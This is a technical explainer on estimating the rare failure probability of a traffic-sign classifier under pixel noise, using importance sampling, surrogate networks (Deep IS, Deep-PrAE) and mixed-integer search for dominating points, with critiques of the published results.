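| 1% too wide | 1.002 | 1.02 | 1.2 |
| 10% too wide | 1.2 | 6.3 | 6.3 million |
| 10% too narrow | 1.3 | 30 | 4 × 10¹² |

These numbers result from the noise lying in a thin shell. Real noise has a typical length of 32, with a standard deviation of 0.7. A proposal that is 10% too wide produces noise with a typical length of 35.2, which is more than four standard deviations too long. With ten inputs, the lengths vary so much relative to their average that a 10% difference is hard to detect.

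Restricting attention to failures doesn't help when the boundary is flat, because the other 1,023 directions run parallel to it and don't affect whether the classifier fails. If the mean is correctly shifted to 4.61u but the spread is 10% too wide, E[weight²]/μ² is about 4 × 10⁷, which is about 85 times the ratio for counting.

Au and Beck (2002), in *Importance Sampling in High Dimensions*, reached the same conclusion in structural engineering. For standard normal inputs, they found that proposals centred on design points, the field's name for dominating points, remain applicable if the covariance matrix stays close to the identity. They suggest that proposals built from random pre-samples are generally not applicable. Beh, Shadmi and Simatos (2023), in *Insight from the Kullback–Leibler divergence into adaptive importance sampling schemes*, state more precisely that the covariance matrix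 must be a finite-rank perturbation of the identity. The tester may therefore change the proposal's variance in a few directions but must leave it unchanged in all the others. For example, doubling the variance in three directions multiplies the average squared weight by only 1.5. As in one dimension, no direction may have less than half the nominal variance.

Deep IS gives every component of its mixture the same covariance as p, so it meets this condition automatically. Its accuracy depends on where it puts the centres. Methods that also learn the covariance from samples must limit how many directions they change it in.

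### When the boundary curves

A flat boundary is the easiest case. The *first-order reliability method*, a standard tool in structural engineering, replaces the true boundary with a flat one at the nearest failure and estimates the failure probability as Φ(−β). *Implications of high-dimensional geometry for structural reliability analysis* observes that this approximation may work well in many high-dimensional engineering problems, but that the method provides no way to tell how accurate it is.

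It can be extremely inaccurate, because a slight curvature in each of 1,023 directions adds up. Let t be the noise component along u and r the length of everything else, and suppose the classifier fails when

t ≥ 10 − 0.005 r².

Near the point 10u, this surface curves as gently as a sphere of radius 100, and 10u is the single nearest failure to the origin. The flat approximation estimates μ as Φ(−10), or about 8 × 10⁻²⁴. But r² is close to 1,023 in any real draw, so the classifier fails once t exceeds about 4.9, and μ is about 10⁻⁶. The flat approximation is therefore too low by about 17 orders of magnitude. If the surface instead curves away from the origin at the same rate, so that failure requires t ≥ 1 + 0.005 r², the nearest failure is only one unit away, but μ is about 10⁻⁹.

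Importance sampling also becomes inefficient. In the first of these examples, the proposal N(10u, I) overshoots the place where failures really happen by about five units. Every draw is a failure, but the method needs about 200 times as many draws as counting. This is the same overshooting problem as in one dimension, but here it is caused by dimensions in which the proposal is correct. Moving the centre back to 5u, where the classifier does not fail, would reduce the number of draws needed to a few thousand. A tester could discover this by running the classifier at several distances along u, with ordinary noise added in the other directions.

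The conditions of the standard theory do not rule out this problem. Li and colleagues give a curvature-corrected formula for the failure probability, which is accurate when the noise is small enough and the number of inputs stays fixed. In the example, the formula gives a probability of nearly 2 even though all its assumptions hold. With 1,023 curved directions, it becomes accurate only at much lower noise levels.

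Suppose the classifier fails whenever the noise is longer than 35.3 units, in any direction, which again gives μ = 2 × 10⁻⁶. The nearest failures then form an entire sphere, so no single one of them can serve as the proposal's centre. The right proposal is centred at the clean image and is about 10% wider than p, although the same widening made the estimate very inefficient with a flat boundary. Katafygiotis and Zuev (2008), in *Geometric insight into the challenges of solving high-dimensional reliability problems*, used the geometry of high-dimensional normal samples to explain how several well-known methods behave. Later researchers warn that the design point and its surroundings can lose their relevance as dimensions are added. The examples here suggest a narrower warning, because the direction of the nearest failure may still be useful even when its distance is not.

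### When there are many failure regions

The failure set may also consist of many regions. Suppose the classifier fails whenever any single pixel's noise exceeds 5.9 standard deviations. The failure set then has 1,024 flat boundaries, one per pixel, all at the same distance from the noise-free image, and μ is again about 2 × 10⁻⁶. A proposal centred on one of the nearest failures covers only one region, so a run of realistic length gives an estimate of about 0.1% of the true failure probability.

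If the tester finds all 1,024 points and mixes the proposals equally, the problem disappears. Each region receives 1/1,024 of the draws but also holds 1/1,024 of μ, so the two effects cancel and about 670 draws still give a 10% relative error. The difficulty is therefore in finding the regions, since their number doesn't make sampling harder once they are found.

The tester also cannot stop at the nearest region, because many slightly farther regions can together be much more probable. One region at distance 5 has a probability of 2.9 × 10⁻⁷. A thousand regions at distance 5.5 have 1.9 × 10⁻⁸ each, but 1.9 × 10⁻⁵ together, so the nearest region holds only 1.5% of the total. A similar problem arises when engineers estimate the probability that a vibrating structure will exceed a limit at any moment during a random load. *First excursion probabilities for linear systems* (2001) treats each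 combination of an output and an instant as its own failure region with its own design point, and found that many neighbouring design points mattered besides the nearest one. A proposal that used this information was remarkably efficient, but it relied on a formula for each design point, which is available for the linear systems in that paper but not for a neural network.

A search for the nearest failure can also end at one farther away. In *Is it time to adjust the sails?*, Breitung gives a two-dimensional example with one failure region 6 units from the origin and another 5 units away on the opposite side. He ran subset simulation, a method that approaches failure through a series of easier thresholds. The early thresholds led the samples towards the farther region, and they stayed there until the end. They missed the nearer region, which has over 99% of the failure probability. Breitung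 concludes that a method must find all the points at minimum distance, and that in high dimensions even this is not enough, because approximations around those points become less efficient.

Li and colleagues' guarantee for the shifted proposal likewise assumes a unique dominating point. They say this assumption is hard to verify in high dimensions, and that if the point doesn't dominate, the shift can increase the variance above that of naive Monte Carlo.

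### How many draws a proposal needs

Wrong directions, wrong widths and missed regions all make q differ from the ideal density, which is p restricted to the failure set S and rescaled. Call this ideal density the target, p_S. The *Kullback–Leibler divergence* puts the difference into one number:

D = the average of log( p_S(x) / q(x) ) over failures x drawn from p_S.

The logarithm is natural. D is zero if q equals the target. It is not symmetric, and with the arguments in this order it grows as q gives less density to likely failures.

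Chatterjee and Diaconis proved that, in a fairly general setting, importance sampling needs a sample of about exp(D). For naive Monte Carlo the ratio p_S/q is 1/μ at every failure, so exp(D) is 1/μ, the number of draws that yields one failure on average. The theorem thus marks the point where estimates start to become meaningful, and a relative error of 10% takes more. For the flat boundary at β = 4.61, the two criteria compare as follows:

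| Proposal | E[weight²] / μ² | exp(D) |
|---|---|---|
| Counting | 500,000 | 500,000 |
| Correct shift | 6.2 | 4.8 |
| Shift 26° off | 410 | 44 |
| Shift 60° off | 10⁹ | 310,000 |
| Correct shift, 10% too wide | 4 × 10⁷ | 32,000 |

The two worst proposals do not beat counting, although the last column suggests they do. The column is misleading because exp(D) is based on an average, and some failures have far larger ratios than others. Beh and colleagues' 2026 paper sharpens the theorem to an exact condition. The estimate converges to μ if and only if the ratio p_S/q of a failure drawn at random from the target, divided by the number of draws n, tends to zero in probability. Roughly, n draws capture the part of μ that lies where the ratio is well below n. For the two worst proposals, the logarithm of the ratio has a standard deviation of about 4, so exp(D) draws would typically recover only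 about half of μ. Allowing for two standard deviations raises the requirement about 3,000-fold, to roughly 9 × 10⁸ and 8 × 10⁷ draws, whereas counting reaches 10% accuracy with 5 × 10⁷.

A proposal can also have a small divergence but weights with infinite variance. Beh and colleagues looked for the normal distribution with the smallest D for a flat boundary. It is narrow along u, since failures barely overshoot the boundary, and its exp(D) tends to about 1.5 however rare the failure is. But its variance along u falls far below one half, so its weights have infinite variance. They conjecture that, once the sample is large enough for both methods to work, counting may converge faster than importance sampling with this proposal. Only shifting the distribution, without narrowing it, makes D slightly larger but keeps the variance of the weights finite.

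### Weight collapse and how to detect it

When the sample is too small for the proposal, a few draws dominate the estimate, a problem called *weight collapse* or weight degeneracy. In the extreme case, the largest weight's share of the total approaches 1, and the estimate effectively rests on a single draw. *Efficient Bayesian inference for two-stage models in environmental epidemiology* (2025) shows a milder case, in which one weight out of 1,000 made up over 40% of the total, a few others were disproportionately large, and the rest were near zero.

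The formula for the weight shows how collapse happens. *Large deviation theory-based adaptive importance sampling for rare events in high dimensions* (Tong and Stadler, 2022) gives the weight for any normal proposal as the square root of the determinant of the covariance matrix, times an exponential that compares the draw's distances from the centres of the original and proposal distributions. If the proposal is 10% too wide in each of 1,024 dimensions, the first factor is 1.1^1,024, or about 10⁴². For a typical draw the exponential is about 10⁻⁴⁷, leaving a weight of about 5 × 10⁻⁵. The weights must still average 1 over many draws, so the difference must come from rare draws that fall closer to the centre than usual, each of which outweighs thousands of others.

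Testers commonly summarise the weights by the *effective sample size*, the square of their sum divided by the sum of their squares. It equals the number of draws if all the weights are equal, and 1 if a single weight makes up the whole total. In the example with one weight above 40% of the total, the effective sample size is at most about 6 out of 1,000. Chatterjee and Diaconis suggested testing convergence with the largest weight's share of the total, which measures much the same thing.

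For failure probabilities, the tester should calculate these figures from the failing draws alone. The correct shift for the flat boundary gives an excellent estimate, but its average squared weight over the whole space is exp(β²), or 1.7 × 10⁹. The huge weights belong to draws that land back towards the clean image, where the classifier answers correctly, so they count as zero in the estimate. A tester who included them would usually see one or two draws dominate and might reject a good proposal. Beh, Shadmi and Simatos prove a related result for the best-fitting normal distribution. They show that as failures become rarer, it can't stay close to both p and the target, though only its closeness to the target matters for μ.

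Mixing the learned proposal with a fixed density that covers the whole space protects against extreme weights. Aeckerle-Willems, Klebanov and Weissmann (2026), in *Error Bounds for Importance Sampling with Estimated Proposal Distributions*, analyse these *defensive mixtures* and how much of the fixed density to include. If 10% of the draws come from p itself, no weight can exceed 10, and E[weight²]/μ² is at most ten times its value for counting. For the shift that was 60° off, this reduces the ratio from 10⁹ to at most 5 million.

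A defensive mixture limits the damage from a missed region only in the long run, since its draws from p reach that region no more often than naive Monte Carlo would. The effective sample size doesn't reveal the omission either. In the example with 1,024 single-pixel regions, 520 draws centred on one of them would give an effective sample size of about 67, with no weight standing out. That figure would be the same if the other 1,023 regions didn't exist, but because they do, the estimate is about a thousand times too low. *Monte-Carlo acceleration* (2017) calls this over-biasing, where the weights in the neglected region are degenerate but go unseen because no draw lands there. By its criterion, a tester may assume convergence only after a reasonably large sample shows no collapse in any part of the failure set, which requires knowing what the parts are.

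## Learning the failure region with a second neural network

With 1,024 inputs, a proposal works only if its centres lie in nearly the right directions, and a tester can't find those directions from a few failing images. Deep IS derives them from the surrogate classifier g. The inputs with g(x) ≥ 0 form the learned failure region, which approximates the failure set S.

### Why the tested classifier is not enough

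The tester can run MicronNet on any image, but each run gives the answer for that image only. To find the failure nearest to a photograph, an optimiser has to compare all the points of S, so it needs an explicit description of S, which the second network is meant to supply.

The second network is a small ReLU network that learns the failure region. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs and replaces a negative result with zero. As long as no neuron switches between zero and a positive value, the network's output is a linear function of the pixels. The learned failure region is therefore a union of flat-sided pieces, which integer programming can search.

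In principle, a tester could write down the tested network in the same way. Arief and colleagues note in their 2021 paper that convolution and max-pooling layers also fit the formulation. The obstacle is size, because the number of yes/no variables grows with the number of neurons. A convolutional network applies each filter at hundreds of positions in the image, and each application counts as a neuron, so even a compact one can have many thousands of neurons, compared with the surrogate's 72. Other systems, such as driving simulators, may have no formula to write down.

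In the traffic-sign experiment, Arief and colleagues gave the surrogate four ReLU layers with 32, 16, 8 and 16 neurons. With 1,024 inputs and a single output, that makes about 33,600 parameters, a fifteenth of MicronNet's number. (Their formula applies the ReLU to the output as well. Then g(x) ≥ 0 would hold for every image, so the real output was presumably linear.)

Because the surrogate's first layer is narrow, its output depends on the image only through 32 weighted sums of pixels, and it ignores noise in the other 992 directions. Training has to find good sums, because with random ones the closest direction the surrogate could represent would typically be about 80° from the direction u of the nearest failure, and a shift 60° off already did worse than counting. Arief and colleagues describe only one surrogate, so it apparently had to use the same 32 sums for all 43 photographs.

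A larger surrogate can fit S better, but it makes the search for dominating points harder. Arief and colleagues showed this in their 2021 paper with Deep-PrAE, a related method that estimates an upper bound on μ. Their test system had five inputs and failed whenever the inputs lay outside a ball. With 10, 15 and 20 hidden neurons, they found 49, 80 and 153 dominating points, and the bound became tighter as the network grew.

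### What the 96.5% accuracy means

Arief and colleagues report that the second network, trained on 40,000 examples, was 96.5% accurate at telling correctly classified unperturbed images from misclassified ones. They don't say how many of the training examples were failures, or whether they measured accuracy on images held back from training.

The share of failures matters a great deal here. MicronNet classifies 98.7% of clean test images correctly. If the 40,000 examples had the same proportions, only 520 would be failures, and a surrogate that always answered "correct" would score 98.7%, which is better than the real one. An accuracy of 96.5% means 1,400 wrong answers, which could be of either kind:

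| Failures among the 40,000 | Score for always answering "correct" | Failures the surrogate may have missed |
|---|---|---|
| 520 (natural proportion) | 98.7% | between none and all |
| 20,000 (balanced) | 50% | between none and 7% |

A result of 96.5% would be respectable on a balanced set, but the benchmark has too few clean photographs that MicronNet misreads to make one. At an error rate of 1.3%, MicronNet would misread only about 670 of the benchmark's 51,840 images, so a balanced set would need about 30 copies of each misread image, or artificially altered images. The number 40,000 is also close to the size of the benchmark's training part, about 39,200 images. If the examples came from that part, and MicronNet had trained on the same images, it probably misread fewer than 520 of them.

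The paper's general description of Deep IS suggests another source, since it assumes that the training inputs come from p. At σ = 0.2, however, 40,000 draws from p would contain 0.08 failures on average, and 92% of such sets would contain none. Perhaps "unperturbed" describes only the images used to measure accuracy, and the training set included images with stronger noise, but the paper doesn't specify this.

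Whatever the composition, the figure does not measure the skill the search needs. When the classifier misclassifies a clean photograph, it is because the photograph is blurred, dark or partly hidden. The search starts from a clear photograph and looks for noise that would cause a misclassification. A surrogate that had learned only that dark images tend to fail could score well on clean photographs and still give the search useless directions.

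Measuring accuracy on noisy images from p wouldn't solve the problem, because a surrogate that always answered "correct" would score 99.9998%. A more useful measure is coverage, the share of μ that lies in parts of S where the surrogate leads the search to place a centre. Measuring coverage directly would require failures in their natural proportions under p, which take very many samples to collect.

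### False alarms and missed regions

The surrogate can mark a harmless region as a failure region, or miss a region where the classifier fails. The first error mostly wastes samples. If the search returns 100 centres and 90 lie in harmless regions, the other ten still receive a tenth of the draws, so the average squared weight is at most ten times what it would be with a proposal that uses only those ten.

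A slightly misplaced boundary also does little harm. In the one-dimensional example, where failure means Z ≥ 4, a proposal centred on the true boundary needs about 450 draws for a 10% relative error. If the surrogate's boundary is at 3, the proposal N(3,1) needs about 930 draws, and if it is at 5, N(5,1) needs about 710. Even a boundary at 2 raises the number only to about 5,300.

Deep IS gives an unbiased estimate however inaccurate the surrogate is, because the original classifier labels the final draws and the proposal has positive density everywhere.

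This may help little in a single run if the surrogate misses a failure region. Suppose failures form two equally probable regions, with flat boundaries 4.61 units from the photograph in perpendicular directions u and u′, and the surrogate finds only the first. The proposal N(4.61u, I) leaves the noise along u′ unchanged, so its draws reach the second region only as often as naive Monte Carlo draws would, about twice in a million. A run of 500,000 draws would contain one such failure on average. These failures must have an average weight of 1 for the estimate to be correct, but their median weight is about 2.4 × 10⁻⁵. A typical hit therefore adds about 1/40,000 of what the second region should contribute. As in the earlier one-dimensional example, nearly every real run would underestimate μ, here by about half.

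A surrogate can also repair such an omission. Arief and colleagues tested this on a system with two inputs, two dominating points and failure probabilities as small as 4 × 10⁻²⁴. They first used the cross-entropy method, which fits a proposal to samples in several rounds. Restricted to a single normal distribution, it found only one of the two points. Its estimates were about 50% too low, though its reported relative error was mostly below 5%. They then trained a surrogate on the samples from this failed attempt and used it to find both points. With real labels in the final step, as in Deep IS, they got an estimate about as good as one from a cross-entropy proposal with two components. This is encouraging, but 10,000 training samples, which can cover a plane fairly well, can't do the same for a 1,024-pixel input space.

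### Finding failures to learn from

To learn where the boundary lies, the surrogate needs examples from both sides. Safe examples are easy to get, but failures near the boundary are rare by definition. *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (Arief, Huang and colleagues, 2020), the first Deep-PrAE paper, suggests drawing training inputs uniformly from a large box around the mean of p. With 1,024 inputs and a box reaching five standard deviations each way, a typical point would lie 92 standard deviations from the centre, nearly three times as far as ordinary noise.

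Adding stronger noise is a simpler way to get failures. The table below assumes 40,000 training images and the idealised flat boundary from the previous section, at a distance of 4.61 units. The last column shows how far the average noise of the failing images would point away from u.

| Noise in the training images | Share that fail | Failures in 40,000 | Typical noise length | Error in direction |
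|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ | 0.0002% | 0.08 | 32 | – |
| 2σ | 1.1% | 420 | 64 | 31° |
| 3σ | 6.2% | 2,500 | 96 | 18° |
| 5σ | 18% | 7,100 | 160 | 15° |

If the boundary is flat, stronger noise gives a better direction. A real boundary probably bends, so the direction learned from images 160 units away may not hold for the failures that p produces, which are 32 units away. The tester has to choose noise strong enough to produce many failures but weak enough to keep them relevant.

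Iterative sampling avoids much of this trade-off. The tester trains a first surrogate, draws a second batch of inputs around that surrogate's dominating points, labels them with the real classifier and trains again. Suppose the first direction is 31° off, as in the second row. If the tester shifts ordinary noise by 4.61 units in that direction, about a quarter of the images fail, so a second batch of 40,000 contains about 10,000 failures. These failures have nearly the same noise length as failures under p. Comparing the average noise of the failing and safe images in this batch gives a direction about 12° off. This reduces E[weight²]/μ² from about 2,300 to about 17.

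Most of the second batch falls in regions that the first surrogate already marked. If the first surrogate missed a region entirely, the new draws are unlikely to land in it, and the next surrogate will probably miss it too.

Renganathan and Booth (2026), in *Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation*, address both the computation needed for training and the risk of missing regions. They criticise methods with separate training and estimation stages, such as Deep IS, because most training runs probably fall outside the failure set and don't contribute to the estimate. In their method, which aims to need only hundreds of runs, each new run improves the surrogate and the proposal and also counts towards the estimate. The surrogate is a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives predictions with their uncertainty. The proposal always includes some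 draws from p, so sampling eventually reaches every part of the input space. They prove that the proposal converges to the ideal density as the number of runs grows, and report that the method needs fewer runs than earlier ones on synthetic and real-world problems.

The convergence result requires an unlimited number of runs. In a few hundred runs, draws from p will almost never hit a region with probability 10⁻⁶. The method has an advantage over pass-or-fail labels because the tested system returns a number that shows how close each input came to failure. An image classifier can often supply such a number too, namely the gap between its score for the true class and its highest score for any other class. If this gap were an exactly linear function of the noise, 1,025 ordinary noisy images would be enough to calculate u, even if none were misclassified. Deep IS discards this information by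 recording only whether each run failed.

The rest of the method would need changes to work on raw pixels. Gaussian processes typically measure the similarity of two inputs by the distance between them, but any two independent noise patterns with 1,024 entries lie about 45 units apart, give or take one unit. The proposal also places a small bell curve on each sampled point. With 500 points and 1,024 inputs, the standard rule that Renganathan and Booth use makes each bell curve almost as wide as p. Even if all 500 points were failures, the draws would be far too noisy, as with any proposal centred directly on failing images.

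### How Deep-PrAE turns safe samples into an upper bound

Deep-PrAE gives up the unbiased estimate to protect against missed regions. It estimates the probability of a larger region that is certain to contain S, provided that S is orthogonally monotone. If the origin is placed so that all failures have positive coordinates, this means that whenever an input x fails, every input at least as large as x in all coordinates fails too.

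Under this condition, a single safe sample certifies a whole box. If the system is safe at x, it must also be safe at every point between the origin and x, because a failure at any of those points would imply a failure at x. The union of these boxes over all safe samples is the *orthogonally monotone hull*. Everything outside it forms an outer region that contains S without exception. (The 2022 paper at one point describes the hull as built from dangerous samples, but its formula uses the safe ones.)

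Sampling directly from this outer region is inefficient, because its boundary is a staircase whose many corners can become dominating points. Deep-PrAE therefore smooths the boundary with a surrogate:

1. Train a network on all the labelled samples, safe and failing. It gives each input a score, and inputs with scores of at least κ count as failures.
2. Choose the highest threshold κ at which every input that the network calls safe lies inside the hull.
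3. Find the dominating points of the resulting failure region and build a proposal around them.
4. Draw from the proposal and average the weights of all draws in the network's failure region, without running the tested system again.

Step 4 is the main difference from Deep IS. Since the network's region contains S, the average converges to a probability of at least μ. Arief and colleagues prove that, for monotone S and under some technical conditions, the estimate falls below (1 − ε)μ with probability at most δ, for any chosen ε and δ between 0 and 1. The number of draws required grows only polynomially in log(1/μ). The guarantee holds with a fixed number of training samples, even if the network is badly trained. But it is one-sided, so the estimate may be far too high.

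Suppose, for example, that a system has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, which are independent standard normal variables, and that it fails when both are positive and x₁ + x₂ ≥ 6. The most probable failure is (3, 3), and μ is 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. The tester has three safe samples, (1, 4.5), (2.5, 3) and (4, 1.5). The second sample shows that every point in the box with x₁ between 0 and 2.5 and x₂ between 0 and 3 is safe. Together, the boxes from the three samples form a staircase with inner corners at (1, 3), (2.5, 1.5) and (4, 0).

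Suppose the network's score depends only on x₁ + x₂, and that training puts its boundary at 5.8, close to the true value of 6. The point (2.6, 1.6) lies below this boundary but just outside the staircase, so no safe sample certifies it. The tester has to lower the boundary until all such points are on the failure side, which happens at x₁ + x₂ = 4, the sum at all three corners. With ten safe samples evenly spaced from (0.5, 5) to (5, 0.5), the boundary would only have to move to 5:

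| Safe samples | Bound from the staircase | Network's boundary | Bound from the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6.4 × 10⁻⁴ (58 × μ) | x₁ + x₂ = 4 | 2.3 × 10⁻³ (210 × μ) |
| 10 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ (10 × μ) | x₁ + x₂ = 5 | 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ (18 × μ) |

All four bounds are valid, and more safe samples make them tighter. The network's region always contains the staircase region, so its exact bound is never tighter, but it has an advantage in sampling. In the two-input test by Arief and colleagues, the network's region had only two dominating points, compared with 64 for the staircase. At the setting where failures were rarest, the relative error was about 40% for the network estimate and over 500% for the staircase estimate.

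They also found that the staircase estimates were up to 100 times higher than the network's, and attributed this to the superfluous dominating points. This explanation seems incomplete, because extra points make an estimate noisier without changing its average. In another of their tests, on a ten-step random walk, Deep-PrAE's bounds were at most 2.5 times the true probability.

### Why pixel noise is unlikely to be monotone

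The guarantee depends on monotonicity. Suppose the two-input system also fails in a small square of side 0.2 centred on (1.5, 1.5). All ten safe samples remain safe, so the tester obtains the same upper bound of 2.0 × 10⁻⁴. The true failure probability is now 6.8 × 10⁻⁴, more than three times that bound, because the square lies inside the boxes that the tester counts as safe.

In some systems, monotonicity has a physical basis. If the car ahead brakes hard enough to cause a collision, a collision will usually still happen if it brakes harder. There is no similar reason to expect monotonicity in pixel noise. Suppose a noise pattern makes the classifier misread a stop sign, and every pixel's noise is then raised to the level of the highest one, typically about 3.2σ. No pixel is darker than before, so monotonicity requires the classifier to fail again. But the new image is the original photograph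 made uniformly brighter, and a good classifier should still read it unless σ is so large that the picture washes out.

A tester could define "more extreme" separately for each pixel, as brighter for some and darker for others. This would work for a single flat boundary, but the tester would need to know the sign of all 1,024 entries of u. It also fails when there are several kinds of failure. Brightening a pixel may make a 30 look more like an 80 and less like a 50, so neither brighter nor darker is the right definition for both mistakes.

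Another option is to measure noise relative to the photograph and require monotonicity only among noise patterns with the same combination of positive and negative pixels. Each safe sample then certifies only patterns with its own combination. There are 2¹⁰²⁴ combinations, or about 10³⁰⁸, so 40,000 samples would leave almost all of them with no certified points.

Arief and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee doesn't apply to systems that aren't monotone. They suggest training a mapping to a latent space in which the failure set becomes monotone, but leave this for future work. The 2022 paper applies the bound to traffic signs without explaining why pixels would satisfy the monotonicity condition.

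### Why the bound loosens as inputs are added

Even if pixel noise were monotone, the hull of 40,000 safe samples from p would contain practically none of the probability, so the upper bound on μ would be practically 1. A safe sample certifies a new input only if the new input is no larger in every coordinate. When both come from p, the chance of this is one half per coordinate, or 2⁻ᵈ for d coordinates. That is 25% for two coordinates, 0.003% for 15, and about 10⁻³⁰⁸ for 1,024. The bounds that Arief and colleagues report for traffic signs are only about 10 to 14 times their reference value. To get such tight bounds from a hull, they would have needed safe images far brighter than the photographs in nearly every pixel, and they mention none.

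The theory points the same way. Arief and colleagues bounded the probability that Deep-PrAE marks a safe input as a failure. Their formula contains a gap t, which describes how finely the training samples cover the space. For n samples drawn uniformly from a box with sides of length M, and a confidence level of 1 − δ, it works out as

t = 3M × [(log n + log(1/δ)) / n]^(1/d).

With 40,000 samples and 95% confidence, this gives:

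| Inputs | Gap t | Increase in samples needed to halve t (ignoring the logarithm) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.055 M | 4-fold |
| 15 | 1.8 M | 33,000-fold |
| 1,024 | 3.0 M | 10³⁰⁸-fold |

At 15 inputs, the theorem already allows a gap larger than the box itself, so it gives a tester no assurance that the bound is tight. The bound may still be tight, since a network can do better than the theorem guarantees.

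The threshold search also becomes harder. The exact check that the network's safe region fits inside the hull uses one yes/no variable for each input of each safe sample, or about 41 million for 40,000 samples of 1,024 pixels. A tester can remove samples whose boxes lie inside other samples' boxes without affecting the bound, but with this many inputs hardly any will. Discarding more samples at random keeps the bound valid but makes it looser.

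Arief and colleagues say that the bound loosens very fast as inputs are added, and attribute this to the difficulty of exploring the boundary of S well enough. Their remedy, Iterative Robust Deep IS, collects the training samples in several batches. After each batch except the last, it trains a network, finds the dominating points and draws the next batch around them, with labels from the real system. It adjusts the threshold to the hull and computes the bound only after the last batch. If S is monotone, the bound stays valid however the tester chose the samples, because every point in a safe sample's box is also safe.

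The extra batches tightened the bound in both experiments but required repeated searches for dominating points. They can't make the hull useful in 1,024 dimensions, however. If the new samples lie 4.61 units closer to failure, with the shift spread evenly over all the pixels, the chance that one of them certifies a fresh draw from p rises from 10⁻³⁰⁸ to about 10⁻²⁷⁴.

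## Finding the most likely failures in the learned region

After the surrogate classifier g has learned a failure region, Deep IS searches for the region's dominating points, which will be the centres of the proposal. An optimiser finds them one at a time, starting with the most probable. In the traffic-sign experiment this took so long that Arief and colleagues stopped the search with most of the points still missing, so the quality of their estimate depends partly on how much the missing points matter.

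### What makes a point dominating

As before, put the clean photograph at the origin and measure the noise in units of σ, so that the most probable failure is the nearest one. Call this point a. The inequality

a·(x − a) ≥ 0

describes a half-space, which is everything on or beyond the flat surface that passes through a at a right angle to the line from the photograph. Huang, Lam and Zhao (2018), in *Rare-Event Simulation Without Structural Information*, call a a dominating point if this half-space contains every failure. If the failure set is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two failures stays inside the set, its nearest point always qualifies.

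Other sets need several points. Bai and colleagues define a *dominating set* as a list of boundary points whose half-spaces together contain every failure, where removing any point would leave some failure uncovered. Nearer points are more significant.

Noise with only two entries, x₁ and x₂, can be plotted on a plane with the photograph at the origin. Suppose one failure region is a square to the right, with x₁ between 3 and 5 and x₂ between −1 and 1, and the other is a square above, with x₁ between −1 and 1 and x₂ between 4 and 6. The nearest failure is (3, 0), and its half-space is everything to the right of the line x₁ = 3. This half-space contains the whole right-hand square but none of the upper one, so the list must also include (0, 4), whose half-space is everything above the line x₂ = 4.

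A third, smaller square with corners at (4, 2) and (5, 3) would be a separate failure region with its own nearest point. It would not need its own dominating point, because it lies to the right of the line x₁ = 3. The number of dominating points can therefore differ from the number of failure regions.

The half-spaces limit the weights of the failures inside them. Suppose the proposal is an equal mixture of r normal distributions, one centred on each dominating point. Any failure in the half-space of a dominating point a has a weight of at most r × exp(−|a|²/2), where |a| is the distance from the photograph to a. In the picture, this limit is 0.022 for failures to the right of the line and 0.0007 for those above x₂ = 4. Failures outside every half-space have no such limit.

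### The search

Huang, Lam and Zhao (2018) introduced the search in *Designing Importance Samplers to Simulate Machine Learning Predictors via Optimization*. Deep IS applies it to the surrogate:

1. Find the x with the smallest |x|² that satisfies g(x) ≥ 0, and put it on the list as a₁.
2. Exclude its half-space by adding the constraint a₁·(x − a₁) < 0.
3. Find the nearest failure that satisfies all the constraints so far, add it to the list, and exclude its half-space too.
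4. Repeat step 3 until no learned failure remains.
5. Place a normal distribution with the covariance of p on each listed point, and mix them in equal shares.

In the two-square picture, the first round gives (3, 0), the second gives (0, 4), and a third finds nothing left.

With a ReLU surrogate, the search must end. The learned region is a union of flat-sided convex pieces, and each new half-space covers whatever remains of at least one piece, so there can't be more rounds than pieces. Without flat sides, the search might never end. For example, if the failure set were everything outside a ball, each half-space would touch the ball at a single point, and no finite number of half-spaces would cover the whole set.

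The same list can be used at every noise level. When σ is the same for every pixel, changing it rescales all distances by the same factor, so the nearest failure remains the nearest.

A simpler method is to sample many inputs and use the failure closest to the photograph. Huang and colleagues tried this on a problem with two input variables and a disc-shaped failure set, and it needed roughly half as many samples as uniform sampling for the same accuracy. They also proved that, for a convex failure set, centring the proposal at a distance d from the true dominating point raises the upper bound on the average squared weight by a factor of exp(d²), which is 2.7 for one unit, 55 for two and 8,100 for three. With 1,024 pixels, even the closest failure in a sample of ordinary noise is around 30 units away, so the tester has to compute the dominating point by optimisation.

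### One neuron as linear constraints

Optimisation programs handle linear constraints well, but a ReLU neuron, which turns a weighted sum v into the output s = max(v, 0), isn't linear. The standard solution is to give each neuron a yes/no variable z, equal to 1 if the neuron is active and 0 if it is not, and to replace the maximum with four linear constraints:

- s ≥ v
- s ≥ 0
- s ≤ v + M(1 − z)
- s ≤ Mz

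M is a fixed number larger than any value of v, positive or negative, that can occur in the search. Take a neuron with v = 2x₁ − x₂ − 1, and let M be 10:

| Inputs (x₁, x₂) | v | If z = 1 | If z = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | 4 | s = 4 | impossible, since s ≥ 4 and s ≤ 0 |
| (1, 3) | −2 | impossible, since s ≤ −2 and s ≥ 0 | s = 0 |

Each row allows only one value of z, and that value gives the correct output. Once every z has a value, the network is linear, and finding the nearest failure becomes a routine problem. An optimization problem that has both yes/no and ordinary variables is called a *mixed-integer program*. *Rare-Event Simulation for Neural Network and Random Forest Predictors* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2022) also applies the approach to random forests, which combine many decision trees.

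The traffic-sign surrogate has 72 neurons, so it needs 72 yes/no variables and about 288 constraints, plus one constraint for g(x) ≥ 0 and one for each point already found. The yes/no variables have 2⁷², or about 4.7 × 10²¹, possible combinations, which would take about 150,000 years to check at a billion per second.

Solvers avoid checking most combinations of values for z. They first let z take fractional values, which makes the problem easy and gives a lower bound on the distance to any failure. They then fix the variables one by one, and discard a group of combinations when its lower bound exceeds the distance to a failure already found.

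The choice of M determines how well this works. At the input (1, 3), where the correct output is 0, a fractional z of 0.4 allows an output of 4. With M = 1,000, z = 0.499 allows an output of 499. The neurons can then output almost anything, so the lower limits become uninformative and the solver can discard very little. Too small an M is worse. With M = 3, the input (3, 1) satisfies the constraints for neither value of z, so the solver excludes a possible image and may miss the nearest failure. Normal noise has no upper limit, so a tester can calculate a safe M only after deciding how far from the photograph to search. Arief and colleagues say only that M is a practical upper bound.

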